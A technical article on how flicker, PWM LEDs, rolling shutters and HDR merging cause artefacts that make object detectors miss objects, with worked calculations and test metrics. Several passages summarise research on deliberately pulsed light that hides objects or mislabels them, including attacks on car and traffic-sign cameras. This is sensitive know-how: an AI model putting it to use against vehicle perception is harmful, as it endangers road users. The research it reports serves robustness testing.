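# How object detectors fail on camera and lighting artefacts, and how testing and training reduce the failures

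## How an image is formed and how a detector is scored

An object detector is a program that draws a box around each object it finds in a picture and gives the box a label and a confidence score from 0 to 1. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) ran a detector on video from the front camera of a Tesla Model 3, and its confidence in detecting a car fell from 0.98 to 0.03 when that car's emergency lights came on. The car was the same, but the light reaching the lens and the way the camera processed it had changed. Artefacts are features of an image that come from the camera, its software or the timing of the light rather than from the objects in the scene. Predicting them requires knowing where each one enters between the light source and the detector.

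### From the lamp to the model

Many lamps flicker, meaning their brightness rises and falls many times a second, usually too fast for people to notice. Manufacturers often dim LEDs by pulse-width modulation (PWM), which switches them fully on and off and varies the share of time they are on (the duty cycle). A camera that records different rows of the picture at different moments can turn flicker into banding, a set of bright and dark stripes across the image.

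The light then strikes an object, and part of it reaches the camera. Shadows and weather affect the light before it arrives, and a shiny surface may reflect the lamp's light directly into the camera, causing glare. If the object moves while the sensor is collecting light, its image smears, an effect called motion blur.

Light from a bright source scatters inside the lens and causes flare, which appears as veils, streaks or spots that are not in the scene. Coatings reduce flare but do not eliminate it, and Feldman and colleagues note that fine scratches from everyday use are one of its causes. Lenses also deliver less light to the edges of the sensor than to its centre. Camera software normally corrects this with a map from the factory.

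A light-sensitive element cannot tell colours apart, so a mosaic of colour filters covers the camera's sensor. The usual mosaic, the Bayer pattern, repeats a square of one red, one blue and two green pixels. Software estimates the two missing colours at each pixel from its neighbours, a step called demosaicing. Two thirds of the colour values in a finished photograph are therefore estimates (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021, *Mobile Computational Photography*). These estimates are most likely to be wrong around fine detail. When a scene contains a pattern too fine for the pixel grid to record, such as a distant fence or a striped shirt, false coarse patterns appear in the image, an effect called aliasing. Aliasing affects red and blue more than green because each occupies only one pixel in four. Some car cameras replace some of the coloured pixels with clear ones, so even the raw colours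 differ between types of camera.

The sensor converts light into charge and the charge into numbers. These numbers contain noise, partly from heat in the electronics and partly because light arrives in discrete photons. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the count varies by about the square root of N. The variation is 10% at 100 photons and 1% at 10,000, which is why dark regions look grainy. A pixel can also fill up, and everything brighter is then recorded as the same white, which is called clipping. Delbracio and colleagues put a typical phone sensor at 1,024 brightness levels, against 4,096 to 16,384 for a large single-lens reflex camera. Some cameras capture a wider range of brightness by merging several exposures of the same scene. If something moves between the exposures and the software aligns them badly, a ghost of the object remains along its edges.

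The raw readings go next to the image signal processor, the hardware or software that turns them into a finished picture. *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision* (2017) lists the stages common to nearly all of these processors as noise removal, demosaicing, colour transformation, gamut mapping, tone mapping and compression, and adds that a modern processor may contain hundreds of proprietary stages. Gamut mapping fits the colours into the range a display can show, and tone mapping reduces the sensor's 10 to 14 bits per colour to the 8 to 10 of an ordinary image file. Each stage can leave artefacts in the picture. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *ILLRAW*, point out that noise removal can also remove fine structure, particularly in dark areas and next to overexposed ones. Designers built these stages around human perception of colour and brightness, but most detectors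 learn from their output.

Two manufacturers can buy the same processor and tune it differently. According to Delbracio and colleagues, makers may even sell the same camera with different colour settings in different parts of the world. So cameras with the same sensor part number can produce different pictures, and a firmware update alone may change a camera's pictures.

The last step is resizing, since a detector usually works on a smaller image than the camera delivers. Shrinking the image without smoothing it first can introduce aliasing a second time. A neural network also shrinks the image as it passes from layer to layer, which can introduce aliasing a third time.

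*SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), a review of the cameras in self-driving cars, describes how software at the end of the chain sends settings such as exposure back to the sensor. A lamp that enters one corner of the view can therefore change the entire image in the frames that follow.

### Exposure, and when each row is exposed

Three settings control how bright a picture comes out. The exposure time is how long each sensor row collects light for one image. Doubling it doubles both the light collected and the length of any motion blur. The aperture is the opening of the lens, which is fixed on most phones. A wider aperture admits more light but keeps a narrower range of distances in focus. Sensitivity, or ISO, sets how much the camera amplifies the signal after the sensor has collected it. Going from ISO 200 to ISO 3200 makes the picture sixteen times brighter for the same light,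 but it amplifies the photon noise just as much, so the picture is no less grainy.

In most cameras, an auto exposure routine chooses the exposure settings from measurements such as the average brightness of the scene. When a headlamp comes into view, the routine may shorten the exposure, which leaves a pedestrian beside the road very dark in the image. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, say that these routines are designed to produce pictures that please people, and that different settings may work best for a model.

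The image also depends on when each row of the sensor collects light. A global shutter exposes all rows over the same interval, while a rolling shutter starts each row slightly later than the one above it. The delay between neighbouring rows is called the row time. Rolling shutters are common because they are cheap, use little power and allow high frame rates (Zhang, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026, *Rolling Shutter Camera Self-Calibration*). However, the top and bottom of the image show different moments, so moving objects lean or stretch, and a shaking camera makes the whole picture wobble.

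One imaginary camera will serve for worked examples from here on. It has a rolling shutter, 1,080 rows, a row time of 15 microseconds and a rate of 30 frames a second. Its readout time is

1,080 × 15 microseconds = 16,200 microseconds = 16.2 milliseconds.

The camera starts a new frame every 33.3 milliseconds, and the readout takes about 49% of that interval. The camera records the bottom of an object 400 rows tall 6 milliseconds after the top. These figures do not depend on the exposure time. If the camera exposes each row for only 1 millisecond, motion blur nearly vanishes, but the last row still starts about 16.2 milliseconds after the first, and a moving object leans just as much in the image.

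The example camera is realistic. In *Correction of the influence of rolling shutter detectors*, Shrbený, Borovička and colleagues (2026) measured the readout times of security cameras and two camera modules from a meteor network, because they needed exact times to compute the speed of meteors. Some of their measurements follow, with row times calculated by dividing the readout time by the number of rows.

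| Camera | Rows | Readout time (ms) | Row time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example camera | 1,080 | 16.2 | 15.0 |
| Dahua HFW5442 | 1,520 | 14.0 | 9.2 |
| Dahua HFW4421 | 1,520 | 16.2 | 10.7 |
| Dahua HFW3841 | 2,160 | 32.0 | 14.8 |
| Sony IMX291 | 1,080 | 32.2 | 29.8 |
| Dahua HFW3441-S2 | 1,520 | 38.7 | 25.4 |

Phones can be even faster. *Estimating sub-frame time differences in camera image sequences* (2026) gives an average of 6.58 microseconds per row for one smartphone.

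Most manufacturers do not specify the readout time, and a guess can be far off. One published correction for meteor cameras assumed that the readout fills the whole frame interval, which for the example camera would give 33.3 milliseconds, about twice the true figure. Shrbený and colleagues tried four ways of measuring it on a single camera, and the precision varied widely. Rotating the camera past a vertical line gave 19 milliseconds with an uncertainty of 44, too uncertain to be useful, whereas filming a strip of LEDs synchronised to satellite time gave 16.27 with an uncertainty of 0.06. Changing the resolution altered the readout time on some cameras but not others, so each measurement applies only to one camera in one mode.

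### How a detector is scored

A classifier assigns one label to a whole image. A detector must find each object, label it and draw a box around it, so it can fail in more ways. It can miss an object, report one that is not there, assign the wrong label, or put the box in the wrong place.

Detectors produce many boxes with low confidence, so whoever deploys one must choose a threshold below which the system discards them. *Benchmarking pig detection and tracking under diverse and challenging conditions* (2025) describes how a lower threshold usually raises recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds, but lowers precision, the share of its boxes that are right. A threshold of 0.5 removes the car with the flashing lights, while 0.02 keeps it, very likely along with many false alarms. *RipBench* (2026), a benchmark for spotting dangerous currents off beaches, sets each model's threshold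 by trying several on a validation set, a group of images held back from training. This is sensible, but it ties the threshold to the lighting and cameras that produced the validation set.

Evaluators measure how well a predicted box fits the true box with intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. IoU is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. A predicted box counts as correct if its label matches and its IoU reaches a chosen threshold, often 0.5.

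Average precision combines precision and recall into one number. The evaluator ranks every box for one kind of object by confidence, works down the list computing precision and recall, plots precision against recall and takes the area under the curve. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) defines mean average precision (mAP) as the mean of these areas over all kinds of object. Some authors also use "mean" for an average over IoU levels, so it is worth checking which is meant. Two common versions are mAP@50, which requires an IoU of at least 0.5, and mAP@50:95, which averages the results at ten IoU levels from 0.50 to 0.95.

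Suppose a test set contains ten cars and the detector finds nine of them, with perfect boxes and no false alarms. Precision stays at 1 up to a recall of 0.9, and recall goes no higher because the detector misses the tenth car. Both versions of the score are therefore 0.90.

Now suppose the detector finds all ten, but one box is badly placed. The car measures 100 by 100 pixels, and the box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. The overlap is 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels, the union is 12,000, and the IoU is 0.67. The box passes at the IoU thresholds of 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65 and fails at the six stricter ones. If it also has the lowest confidence of the ten, mAP@50 is 1.00 and mAP@50:95 is 0.94. If all ten boxes are shifted in the same way, mAP@50 is still 1.00, but mAP@50:95 drops to 0.40. An artefact that displaces or bends objects can therefore have no effect on mAP@50. In *Let's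 Roll*, Hu, Datta and colleagues (2023) found a similar difference between the two scores when they compared global and rolling shutters in simulated street scenes.

Both versions of average precision depend only on the order of the confidences, so a lighting fault can lower the confidences without changing the score. If an artefact halved every confidence in the test set, the score would stay the same, but a system with a fixed threshold of 0.5 would lose every object it had been finding. Real artefacts are less uniform and usually change the order too. Still, a good mAP under bad light does not guarantee that the objects clear the threshold in use, so a test report should also give recall at that threshold.

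### Why a model fails where a person does not

A distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and the images it processes in use. Baek and colleagues distinguish semantic shifts, in which unfamiliar kinds of object appear, from covariate shifts, in which familiar objects look different. Camera and lighting artefacts cause covariate shifts. For example, stripes across a picture of a car change how the car looks, but a person can still easily recognise it.

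The reason the model has trouble is not fully settled. Baek and colleagues conclude from their own photographs that a picture is good for a model when it matches what the model learned in training, and that such a picture may not look good to people. The rest of the explanation is conjecture, though plausible. Training adjusts a network until its answers fit the examples, so if every car door in the examples is evenly lit, training does nothing to prevent the network from relying on evenly lit doors. People have seen cars through railings and under neon signs, so they can recognise that the stripes come from the light.

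On this account, it matters a great deal how rare artefacts are in training data. In *Getting to Know Low-light Images with The Exclusively Dark Dataset*, Loh and Chan (2018) found that low-light images made up about 0.23% of COCO, 0.03% of ImageNet and 1.34% of PASCAL VOC, three influential datasets. Newer datasets may include a larger share, but many detectors still start from weights trained on these.

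Part of the shortage probably arises because photographers choose which pictures to share. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, took their images from Flickr, where amateurs upload their pictures. People presumably delete banded or blown-out photographs before uploading, although that is a guess. *SNAP* (2025) offers some indirect support. It examined the camera settings stored with images in popular datasets and found significant biases in all of them. These settings survive in only 1 to 6% of images in collections gathered from the web at large, against 30 to 60% in those from curated sites such as Flickr, so the evidence is more complete for some datasets than for others.

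The evidence on rolling shutters is weaker. Hu and colleagues state, without giving a count, that most vision datasets consist of global-shutter images and that processing often corrects the skew in the others before a model receives them. The first claim is hard to reconcile with collections of amateur photographs, many of which must come from cameras with rolling shutters. A simpler explanation, also conjecture, may be that most photographs show things that are barely moving, so the skew is present but too small to matter.

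The artefacts described so far are accidental, but an attacker can also produce them on purpose, for instance by modulating a light to create stripes across a rolling-shutter image. Feldman and colleagues treat emergency lights as both an ordinary hazard and a possible means of attack. Kühr and colleagues reviewed 42 papers on security and 35 on robustness, and found that the two groups of researchers worked in parallel with little awareness of each other. Deliberate and accidental artefacts involve the same physics, so an attack is good evidence of what an artefact can do to a detector. But it is poor evidence of how often this happens by accident, because an attacker searches for the worst timing and brightness, while a street lamp's flicker rate depends on its electronics and the mains supply.

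## Predicting when flickering light will spoil an image

A flickering lamp can put dark bands across an image, appear to blink when people see it shining steadily, or be missing from the image altogether. The effect, if any, depends mostly on how fast and how deeply the lamp pulses, how much other, steady light there is, and how the camera times the exposure of each row. An engineer can measure most of these values or estimate a range for them, and so can often predict a flicker fault by calculation.

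### Why lamps pulse

Mains voltage alternates between positive and negative at 50 cycles a second in some countries and 60 in others. A lamp shines equally well whichever way the current flows, but dims each time the voltage passes through zero. This happens twice per cycle, so the light pulses at twice the mains frequency, 100 or 120 times a second. How far it dims depends on the lamp. The filament of an incandescent bulb hardly cools in the few milliseconds between pulses, whereas a fluorescent tube or an LED with a simple power supply can go nearly dark.

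Dimmed LEDs, by contrast, pulse because engineers switch them on and off instead of reducing the current. *An analytic-numerical image flicker study to test novel flicker metrics* (Wittpahl, Deegan and colleagues, 2021) gives two advantages of switching: the range of brightness is wider, and the colour does not shift at low levels. An LED that is on for a tenth of the time looks to people like a steady lamp a tenth as bright. The switching has to be faster than about 90 Hz, or people would see it. Above that, designers can choose any frequency and duty cycle, and Wittpahl and colleagues observe that they rarely consider cameras when they do.

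Such lamps are common. Miller and Irvin (2024), in *What the Flicker is going on here?*, list taillights, daytime running lights, marker lights and dashboard displays among the car parts that frequently use PWM. They recommend much higher frequencies for people's health and comfort, which would also help cameras. Many screens work the same way, and video of them can show bands. *VDFP* (2026), a work on removing these bands, mentions curved stripes and diamond shapes as well as straight stripes.

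Mains flicker is easier to deal with than PWM flicker because it has only two possible frequencies, while a car camera may be exposed to dozens of PWM frequencies on one drive.

### How the flicker enters the picture

Qu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BurstDeflicker*, a dataset for training software that removes flicker, use a simple model of the image. At every pixel,

image = R × (La + Lf),

where R is the share of light that the surface reflects, La is the steady light falling on it and Lf is the flickering light at the moment the camera exposes that row. The flicker-free picture to aim for still includes the flickering lamp, at its average brightness. If k is the steady light divided by the average flickering light, the two pictures differ at each pixel by the factor

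flickering / clean = 1 + (Lf / average Lf − 1) / (k + 1).

If the camera exposes a row while the lamp is completely dark, the row is black when there is no other light (k = 0). It has half its proper brightness when steady and flickering light are equal (k = 1), and 90% when there is nine times as much steady light. Banding on lit surfaces is therefore mainly a problem indoors and at night. A street lamp left on at noon adds so little to the daylight that its flicker makes no visible difference. Flicker still matters in daylight when the lamp itself is the object of interest. If the camera misses a traffic light's pulse in full sun, it records only the sunlight on the lens, and the traffic light looks unlit.

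Qu and colleagues give Lf one of three shapes. Each depends on an angle θ that grows steadily from row to row, by 360 degrees for every mains cycle:

- full-wave: Lf = A × |cos θ|
- half-wave: Lf = A × cos θ where that is positive, otherwise 0
- PWM: Lf = A where cos θ > cos(πD), otherwise 0

A is the peak brightness, which may differ between red, green and blue, and D is the duty cycle. The full-wave shape has two pulses per mains cycle and represents fluorescent lamps. The half-wave shape has one pulse followed by an equally long dark interval. Qu and colleagues assign it to incandescent bulbs, but it only fits a bulb behind a rectifier, because a bulb connected straight to the mains heats up in both halves of the cycle. Even behind a rectifier, the glow of the hot filament fills much of the dark interval. The PWM shape is on for a fraction D of each cycle. Qu and colleagues' formula ties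 this shape to the mains frequency, which has to be replaced with the lamp's own switching frequency for a car's taillight.

The formulas also need adjusting for a particular camera's readout speed and exposure time. Qu and colleagues simulate images of 512 rows at 100,000 to 160,000 rows a second, so each image takes 3.2 to 5.1 milliseconds and covers about a third to three fifths of one full-wave pulse. A camera with a slower readout records several bands per image instead of part of one. The formulas give the lamp's brightness at an instant, whereas a real row collects light throughout the exposure. This difference hardly matters for the dataset's 4,000 real photographs, which Qu and colleagues took at 1/1000 to 1/2000 of a second, but it matters a great deal at the longer exposures usual indoors.

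### Bands under mains lamps

Light that pulses at 100 Hz repeats every 10 milliseconds, or 10,000 microseconds. The example camera starts a new row every 15 microseconds, so the pattern repeats every

10,000 / 15 = 667 rows.

The camera's 1,080 rows hold 1.6 flicker cycles, so each image has one or two dark bands. An object 400 rows tall spans 60% of a cycle and may have a bright top and a dark bottom. An object 50 rows tall spans less than a tenth of a cycle, so it has no visible stripe and is too dark or too bright all over. Someone who checks distant pedestrians only for stripes would therefore miss the effect of flicker on them.

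The same calculation can be reversed to measure a camera's row time cheaply. A tester photographs a white wall under a flickering mains lamp with a short exposure, counts the rows from one dark band to the next, and divides 10 milliseconds (8.33 in a country with 60 Hz mains) by the count. If the camera's rows are very fast, one band may be taller than the image, and the tester then needs a lamp with a higher known frequency.

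Exposure time decides how strong the bands are. Each row averages the lamp's brightness over its own exposure, which Sumner (2020), in *Describing and Sampling the LED Flicker Signal*, treats as sliding a box along the waveform of the light. If the brightness rises and falls as a sine wave f times a second, an exposure of T seconds leaves this fraction of the ripple:

|sin(πfT) / (πfT)|

The bands disappear when the exposure lasts exactly one flicker cycle, because every row then collects light from half a cycle of bright and half a cycle of dark, wherever in the cycle its exposure starts. The same is true for any whole number of cycles.

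| Pulses per second | Rows per cycle | Ripple left at 1 ms | At 5 ms | At 8.33 ms | At 10 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 667 | 98% | 64% | 19% | 0% |
| 120 | 556 | 98% | 50% | 0% | 16% |

A camera with its exposure fixed at 10 milliseconds for use in Europe will show weak bands in North America, and one fixed at 8.33 milliseconds for North America will show slightly stronger bands in Europe. Bands are likely to be worst in the brightest rooms, because auto exposure shortens the exposure there.

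No real lamp follows a perfect sine wave. The full-wave shape is a sum of sine waves at 100 Hz, 200 Hz and higher multiples, and the fraction above applies to each separately. With a 5-millisecond exposure, the 200 Hz part disappears and most of the 100 Hz part remains. If the lamp is the only light in the room, the brightest rows get about 41% more light than the average and the darkest about 41% less. Adding an equal amount of steady light halves both percentages.

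In video, the bands can move from one frame to the next. At 30 frames a second, a 100 Hz lamp completes three and a third cycles per frame, so the bands jump 222 rows, a third of their spacing, and return to the same place every third frame. An object may therefore be dark in one frame and bright in the next two, and a detector may lose and recover it ten times a second. A 120 Hz lamp completes exactly four cycles per frame, so its bands stay where they are. Stationary bands look less alarming on a monitor but can be worse, since an object in the dark band is dark in every frame and combining frames does not help. In reality the mains frequency varies slightly, so the bands drift slowly up or down the picture.

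### LEDs that vanish

A PWM lamp is completely off between pulses, and a short exposure can fall entirely within the gap. Suppose the lamp pulses f times a second with duty cycle D. An exposure of length T catches some light if it begins while the lamp is on, or less than T before the lamp comes on. Those starting moments fill D/f + T seconds out of every cycle of 1/f seconds. If the exposure is equally likely to begin at any moment, the chance of catching some light is

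min(1, D + fT).

The chance that an image catches any light from a flickering lamp is the lamp's duty cycle plus its frequency multiplied by the exposure time. For a 90 Hz lamp with a duty cycle of 0.1 and an exposure of 1 millisecond, that is 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19, so the lamp looks unlit in 81% of images. The chance rises to 55% at 5 milliseconds and 100% at 10. Some of those images catch only part of a pulse, and the exposure must last a whole cycle to collect a full pulse's worth of light every time. Wittpahl and colleagues give 11 milliseconds as the exposure that captures at least one pulse from any lamp at 90 Hz or above. Daylight exposures are far shorter. In *They See Me Rollin'* (2021), Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues found that a surveillance camera used an exposure of 32 microseconds on a sunny day. At that exposure, the same lamp would look lit in about 10% of images.

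Whether the whole lamp vanishes or only part of it depends on its height in the image. The example camera needs 0.3 milliseconds to start the 20 rows of a distant traffic light, so the light is usually either all there or all missing. A roadside message board 300 rows tall takes 4.5 milliseconds. With the same 90 Hz lamp and 1 millisecond exposure, light reaches about 141 rows out of every 741:

(1.11 ms on-time + 1 ms exposure) / 0.015 ms = 141 rows.

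So at most a little under half the board is lit in any one image. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (Martinez-Sanchez, Maquiling and colleagues, 2026) describes the effects on electronic signs at roadworks: characters with missing segments, words cut short, and text that is legible in one frame and not in the next. By the same calculation, a lamp lighting a wall produces a narrow bright band with wide dark gaps. The brightest rows can receive ten times the average light and may clip.

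The formula assumes that exposures are timed at random, but in video the lamp and the camera both run at fixed rates. At 30 frames a second, a 90 Hz lamp completes exactly three cycles per frame, so every exposure starts at the same point in the lamp's cycle. If the lamp is dark in the first frame, it is dark in all of them. With a 91 Hz lamp, each exposure starts a thirtieth of a cycle later than the last, so the exposures move through the whole cycle once a second. The lamp is visible for about 0.2 seconds, in five or six consecutive frames, and then appears dark for about 0.8 seconds.

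In general, a lamp appears to blink at a rate equal to the difference between its frequency and the nearest multiple of the frame rate. Wittpahl and colleagues compare lamps at 180.0 and 180.5 Hz in video at 30 frames a second, where the first does not flicker and the second goes through one cycle every two seconds. They warn that a flickering headlamp may look like a turn signal. Small errors in the camera's clock also matter. Many cameras with a nominal rate of 30 frames a second actually run at 29.97, and the 90 Hz lamp then takes about 11 seconds to complete one apparent cycle and looks dark for 9 of them.

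This makes a large difference to software that relies on several frames. Suppose a system stops tracking a lamp after missing it in ten consecutive frames. If each frame had an independent 81% chance of missing the lamp, all ten would miss it about 12% of the time. The true figure is 51% for the 91 Hz lamp. For the 90 Hz lamp it is 81%, the same as for a single frame, so checking more frames doesn't help at all.

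A global shutter removes the bands, but a flickering lamp still makes the whole room look brighter in some frames and darker in others. A PWM lamp also vanishes from frames as often as it does with a rolling shutter.

### Grading a camera for flicker

Car makers needed a common way to compare how cameras handle flicker. In March 2025, the engineering association IEEE (2025) published IEEE Std 2020-2024, a standard for the image quality of car cameras. Its working group developed three measures of flicker. The definitions below follow the group's drafts, as described by Wittpahl and colleagues, and IEEE may have refined them in the final text.

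The flicker modulation index compares the highest and lowest readings of the light over a whole video:

FMI = 100 × (highest − lowest) / (highest + lowest).

The index is 0 for a steady reading and 100 if the reading ever falls to nothing. When the only light comes from a lamp whose output follows a sine wave down to zero, the index equals the percentages in the table above: 98, 64 and 0 for a 100 Hz lamp at exposures of 1, 5 and 10 milliseconds. Deegan (2022), in *A review of IEEE P2020 flicker metrics*, considers the index particularly useful for banding.

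The flicker detection index is the probability that a lamp stands out from its background in a given frame. The lamp counts as standing out if the reading exceeds the level with the lamp off by at least a chosen proportion, such as 10%. *What is flicker in image quality?*, a guide from the camera test equipment maker Image Engineering, recommends this index for lamps in view, such as oncoming headlights, and the modulation index for surfaces lit by a flickering lamp.

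Modulation mitigation probability, a stricter measure, is the share of frames in which the reading is within a tolerance, again perhaps 10%, of the level expected when the lamp is on. A lamp that is visible in every frame but varies widely in brightness scores 1 on detection and close to 0 on mitigation.

The measures can give conflicting results. Wittpahl and colleagues simulated 24 combinations of frequency, duty cycle and exposure. The modulation index was highest at a duty cycle of 50%, although a lamp with a 10% duty cycle is most likely to vanish from the image. They attribute the lower index at 10% to the weaker signal from short pulses, which had less room to vary. An engineer who chose a camera by its modulation index alone could end up with one that often misses brief pulses.

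They also found a fault in the draft of the third measure, which used as its reference the reading from a steady lamp as bright as the LED at full power (8.25 units in their example). An LED with a 10% duty cycle could give only about 3.3 units at that exposure, even if the camera removed its flicker perfectly, so the camera would fail on every frame. The reference has to be a steady lamp with the same average brightness as the LED. Sumner suggests finding one with a slow light meter or by asking people to match the two by eye.

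A test is unreliable if the lamp's frequency is an exact multiple of the frame rate, because every frame repeats the same measurement. The 90 Hz lamp from the example could then score 0 or 1 on detection, depending on when recording started. Sumner calculated how much of a lamp's cycle would go unobserved in a test that measured a patch 20 rows tall. At 30 frames a second, the largest gap was 318 degrees out of 360 for a 150 Hz lamp, but only 2.2 degrees for a 151 Hz lamp.

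All three measures assess the camera without involving a detector. A modulation index of 40 may be harmless to one model but make another fail. The measures are useful for choosing between two cameras or finding the lamps that a camera handles worst, but checking whether a model still detects pedestrians requires a separate test.

### What stripes do to models

Most of the evidence about models comes from researchers who made the bands on purpose. Köhler and colleagues shone a pulsing light into cameras, and bands appeared on all seven with rolling shutters but not on the one with a global shutter. On two of the cameras, the height of the bands closely matched predictions from exposure time, the light's on-time and row time, which supports the kind of arithmetic used here.

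They then laid the recorded bands over about 7 million frames of driving and surveillance video and ran two detectors on the result. An object counted as hidden if no box in the banded frame overlapped its original box with an IoU above 0.5. The bands hid up to 75% of the objects. The faster detector, SSD, was affected more than Faster R-CNN, and many narrow bands did more harm than a few wide ones covering the same area. Both detectors are old designs, and newer ones may do better or worse.

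In *Invisible Perturbations*, Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020) changed the room light instead. They computed a pattern of coloured pulses, too fast for people to see, to make a classifier give a chosen wrong label, then photographed objects under that light with a phone. The classifier gave the chosen label to up to 84% of the photographs, for instance calling a coffee mug perfume. In simulations, success ranged from 35% to 99% even among the three wrong labels that worked best for each object. The method became less effective as other light in the room grew brighter, and stopped working at exposures longer than 1/250 of a second.

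That last result may not apply to ordinary lamps. The computed pattern relied on fine stripes, which a longer exposure blurs together. Mains flicker is much slower, and by the formula above a 100 Hz ripple keeps 76% of its strength at an exposure of 1/250 of a second.

Cameras that merge several exposures into one high-dynamic-range (HDR) picture can produce a darker picture when a lamp pulses, even though the lamp adds light. The merging software assumes that the light stays the same throughout, so a pulse during only one exposure creates a mismatch in brightness that the software can handle wrongly. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, September 2026) reports tests of pulsed light on eight camera platforms. The picture became extremely dark in 50.0% of frames on an iPhone 16 Pro and 33.7% on a battery-powered security camera. The security camera's own low-visibility response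 came on in all ten trials with pulsed light, and in none of the ten with steady light or the ten with flashes at random frequencies. Pictures this dark would have given a detector little information, but these measurements don't show how many objects it would have missed.

### From deliberate light to accidents

The 75% is probably higher than a bad lamp would cause, because the deliberate stripes differ from accidental ones in ways that mostly make them worse. Köhler and colleagues tried several pulse frequencies and reported most of their results for the one that hid the most objects. They also shone their light straight into the lens, which added brightness to whole rows and washed out the contrast. A flickering ceiling lamp multiplies the brightness of each surface, as in the model of Qu and colleagues, so a car door in a half-dark band is still darker than the wall behind it by the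 same ratio. Noise and clipping distort that ratio in extreme cases, but in general an accidental band should preserve more of the edges that a detector needs. Köhler and colleagues also used daylight exposures of 200 microseconds or less, and ordinary lamps contribute little to a scene in daylight.

An attack also differs from ordinary flicker in its timing. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes an attack in which the stripes must stay in the same place on a sign for many frames, because the vehicle acts only on consistent readings. If the lamp's frequency doesn't match the camera, the stripes roll across the sign and the readings change. To hold them still, the attacker needs information about the particular camera and a running estimate of where the sign is in its view. An ordinary lamp could match a camera by chance, as the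 90 Hz example shows, but nobody adjusts it when the car moves.

The HDR results are harder to dismiss. Flashes at random frequencies brightened the security camera's picture but never triggered its low-visibility response. PWM lamps, however, flash regularly, and Domeke and colleagues cite earlier work in which ordinary LED flicker disturbed HDR capture. The effect they found was strongest in dim surroundings with a bright source close to the camera and pointing almost straight at it, conditions that an oncoming headlamp sometimes meets. It is therefore physically plausible that the effect could happen by accident, but how often it would is unknown.

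Measuring detection accuracy on real, accidental banding, or on flickering LED traffic lights and signs, would settle the matter, but no such measurement appears to exist. The gap is surprising, particularly for traffic lights. According to TIER IV's *What is the LED Flicker Mitigation (LFM)?*, recognising them depends on colour, so a self-driving car has to rely on its cameras alone and cannot use radar or laser ranging to make up for a lamp they miss.

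The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Paul, Rao and colleagues (2022) in *Why is the video analytics accuracy fluctuating*. They pointed a camera at a motionless scene of model cars and people, ran the detector YOLOv5 on every frame and counted the objects it found. Because nothing moved, the count should have stayed the same. The largest change between neighbouring frames was 13.0% of the objects under a fluorescent lamp and 8.7% under a flicker-free lamp. The largest range over ten frames fell from 17.4% to 13.0%. These percentages fit a scene of 23 objects, in which case removing the flicker reduced the largest change between neighbouring frames from three objects to two.

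That effect is small and not cleanly isolated, because changing the lamp may also have changed the brightness, colour and direction of the light. Turning off video compression in the same set-up reduced the worst jump by about as much. Much of the fluctuation remained after both changes, and Paul and colleagues attribute it to the camera's automatic settings. However, their method could underestimate the harm. It registers objects that are detected in some frames and missed in others, so it would not count an object that a stationary dark band hid in every frame.

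There is even less evidence for LED signs. Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues tested their roadworks system on 35 minutes of driving. It recognised 53.85% of the speed limits, which is consistent with 21 of 39 signs, and gave one false alarm and no wrong speeds. The total includes both printed and electronic signs, so it is unclear how many misses were due to flicker. The system also accepts some signs only after tracking them for at least 15 frames, about a second at its usual speed, and this rule alone could explain many of the misses.

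A first estimate of how many objects detectors miss because of banding would take fairly little work. BurstDeflicker contains 4,000 real flickering photographs from 369 scenes, including offices, supermarkets, subway stations and car parks. Qu and colleagues took a flicker-free counterpart of each from the same tripod, so anyone could run a detector on both versions and count the objects it finds only in the clean one. All the flickering photographs have exposures of a millisecond or less, so the result would describe severe rather than typical banding, but it would be the first such figure for light that nobody had aimed at the camera.

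## Estimating how a rolling shutter distorts moving objects

The same delay between rows that turns flicker into bands also makes moving objects lean in the picture. *Scanline-Aware Animatable Gaussian Avatars from Rolling-Shutter Videos* (2026) explains that this differs from motion blur because blur averages the scene over the exposure, while a rolling shutter captures each row at a different moment. The lean is easy to calculate, and for most people and vehicles it is only a few pixels.

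### How far an object leans

For an object moving sideways at a steady speed,

lean = image speed × rows × row time,

where image speed is in pixels a second and "rows" means the number of rows the object spans. On the example camera, an object 400 rows tall moving at 1,000 pixels a second leans by

1,000 × 400 × 0.000015 = 6 pixels.

The angle does not depend on the object's height. Its tangent is image speed times row time, here 0.015, which gives about 0.9 degrees.

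Image speed depends on the lens and the distance as well as the real speed. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2020), in *Object Distance Estimation Using a Single Image*, derived the lean from

image speed = focal length × speed / (pixel size × distance).

They then reversed the calculation to estimate the distance to an upright rod from its lean in photographs taken from a moving car. This worked up to about 10 metres, beyond which the errors grew sharply. Their formula needs correcting because it uses the camera's shutter speed setting in place of the readout time, which Shrbený and colleagues found does not change with exposure.

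Suppose the example camera has 1,920 columns and a lens that covers 60 degrees from side to side. Its focal length is then 1,663 times its pixel size, and some ordinary scenes give these figures:

| Object | Speed and distance | Image speed (pixels/s) | Rows | Lean (pixels) | Lean as share of width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, 0.6 m wide | 1.5 m/s at 10 m | 249 | 283 | 1.1 | 1% |
| Car, 4.5 m long | 50 km/h at 20 m | 1,155 | 125 | 2.2 | 0.6% |
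| Cyclist, 1.8 m long | 25 km/h at 5 m | 2,310 | 599 | 21 | 3% |
| Signpost, 0.1 m wide, filmed sideways from a car | 100 km/h at 5 m | 9,239 | 998 | 138 | 415% |

Calculating how far the object travels while the camera reads its rows is a quick way to check such figures. The car in the table moves 2.6 centimetres, which is negligible for a car. The signpost moves 42 centimetres relative to the camera, about four times its own width. The distortion therefore matters most for tall, narrow objects close to a fast-moving camera.

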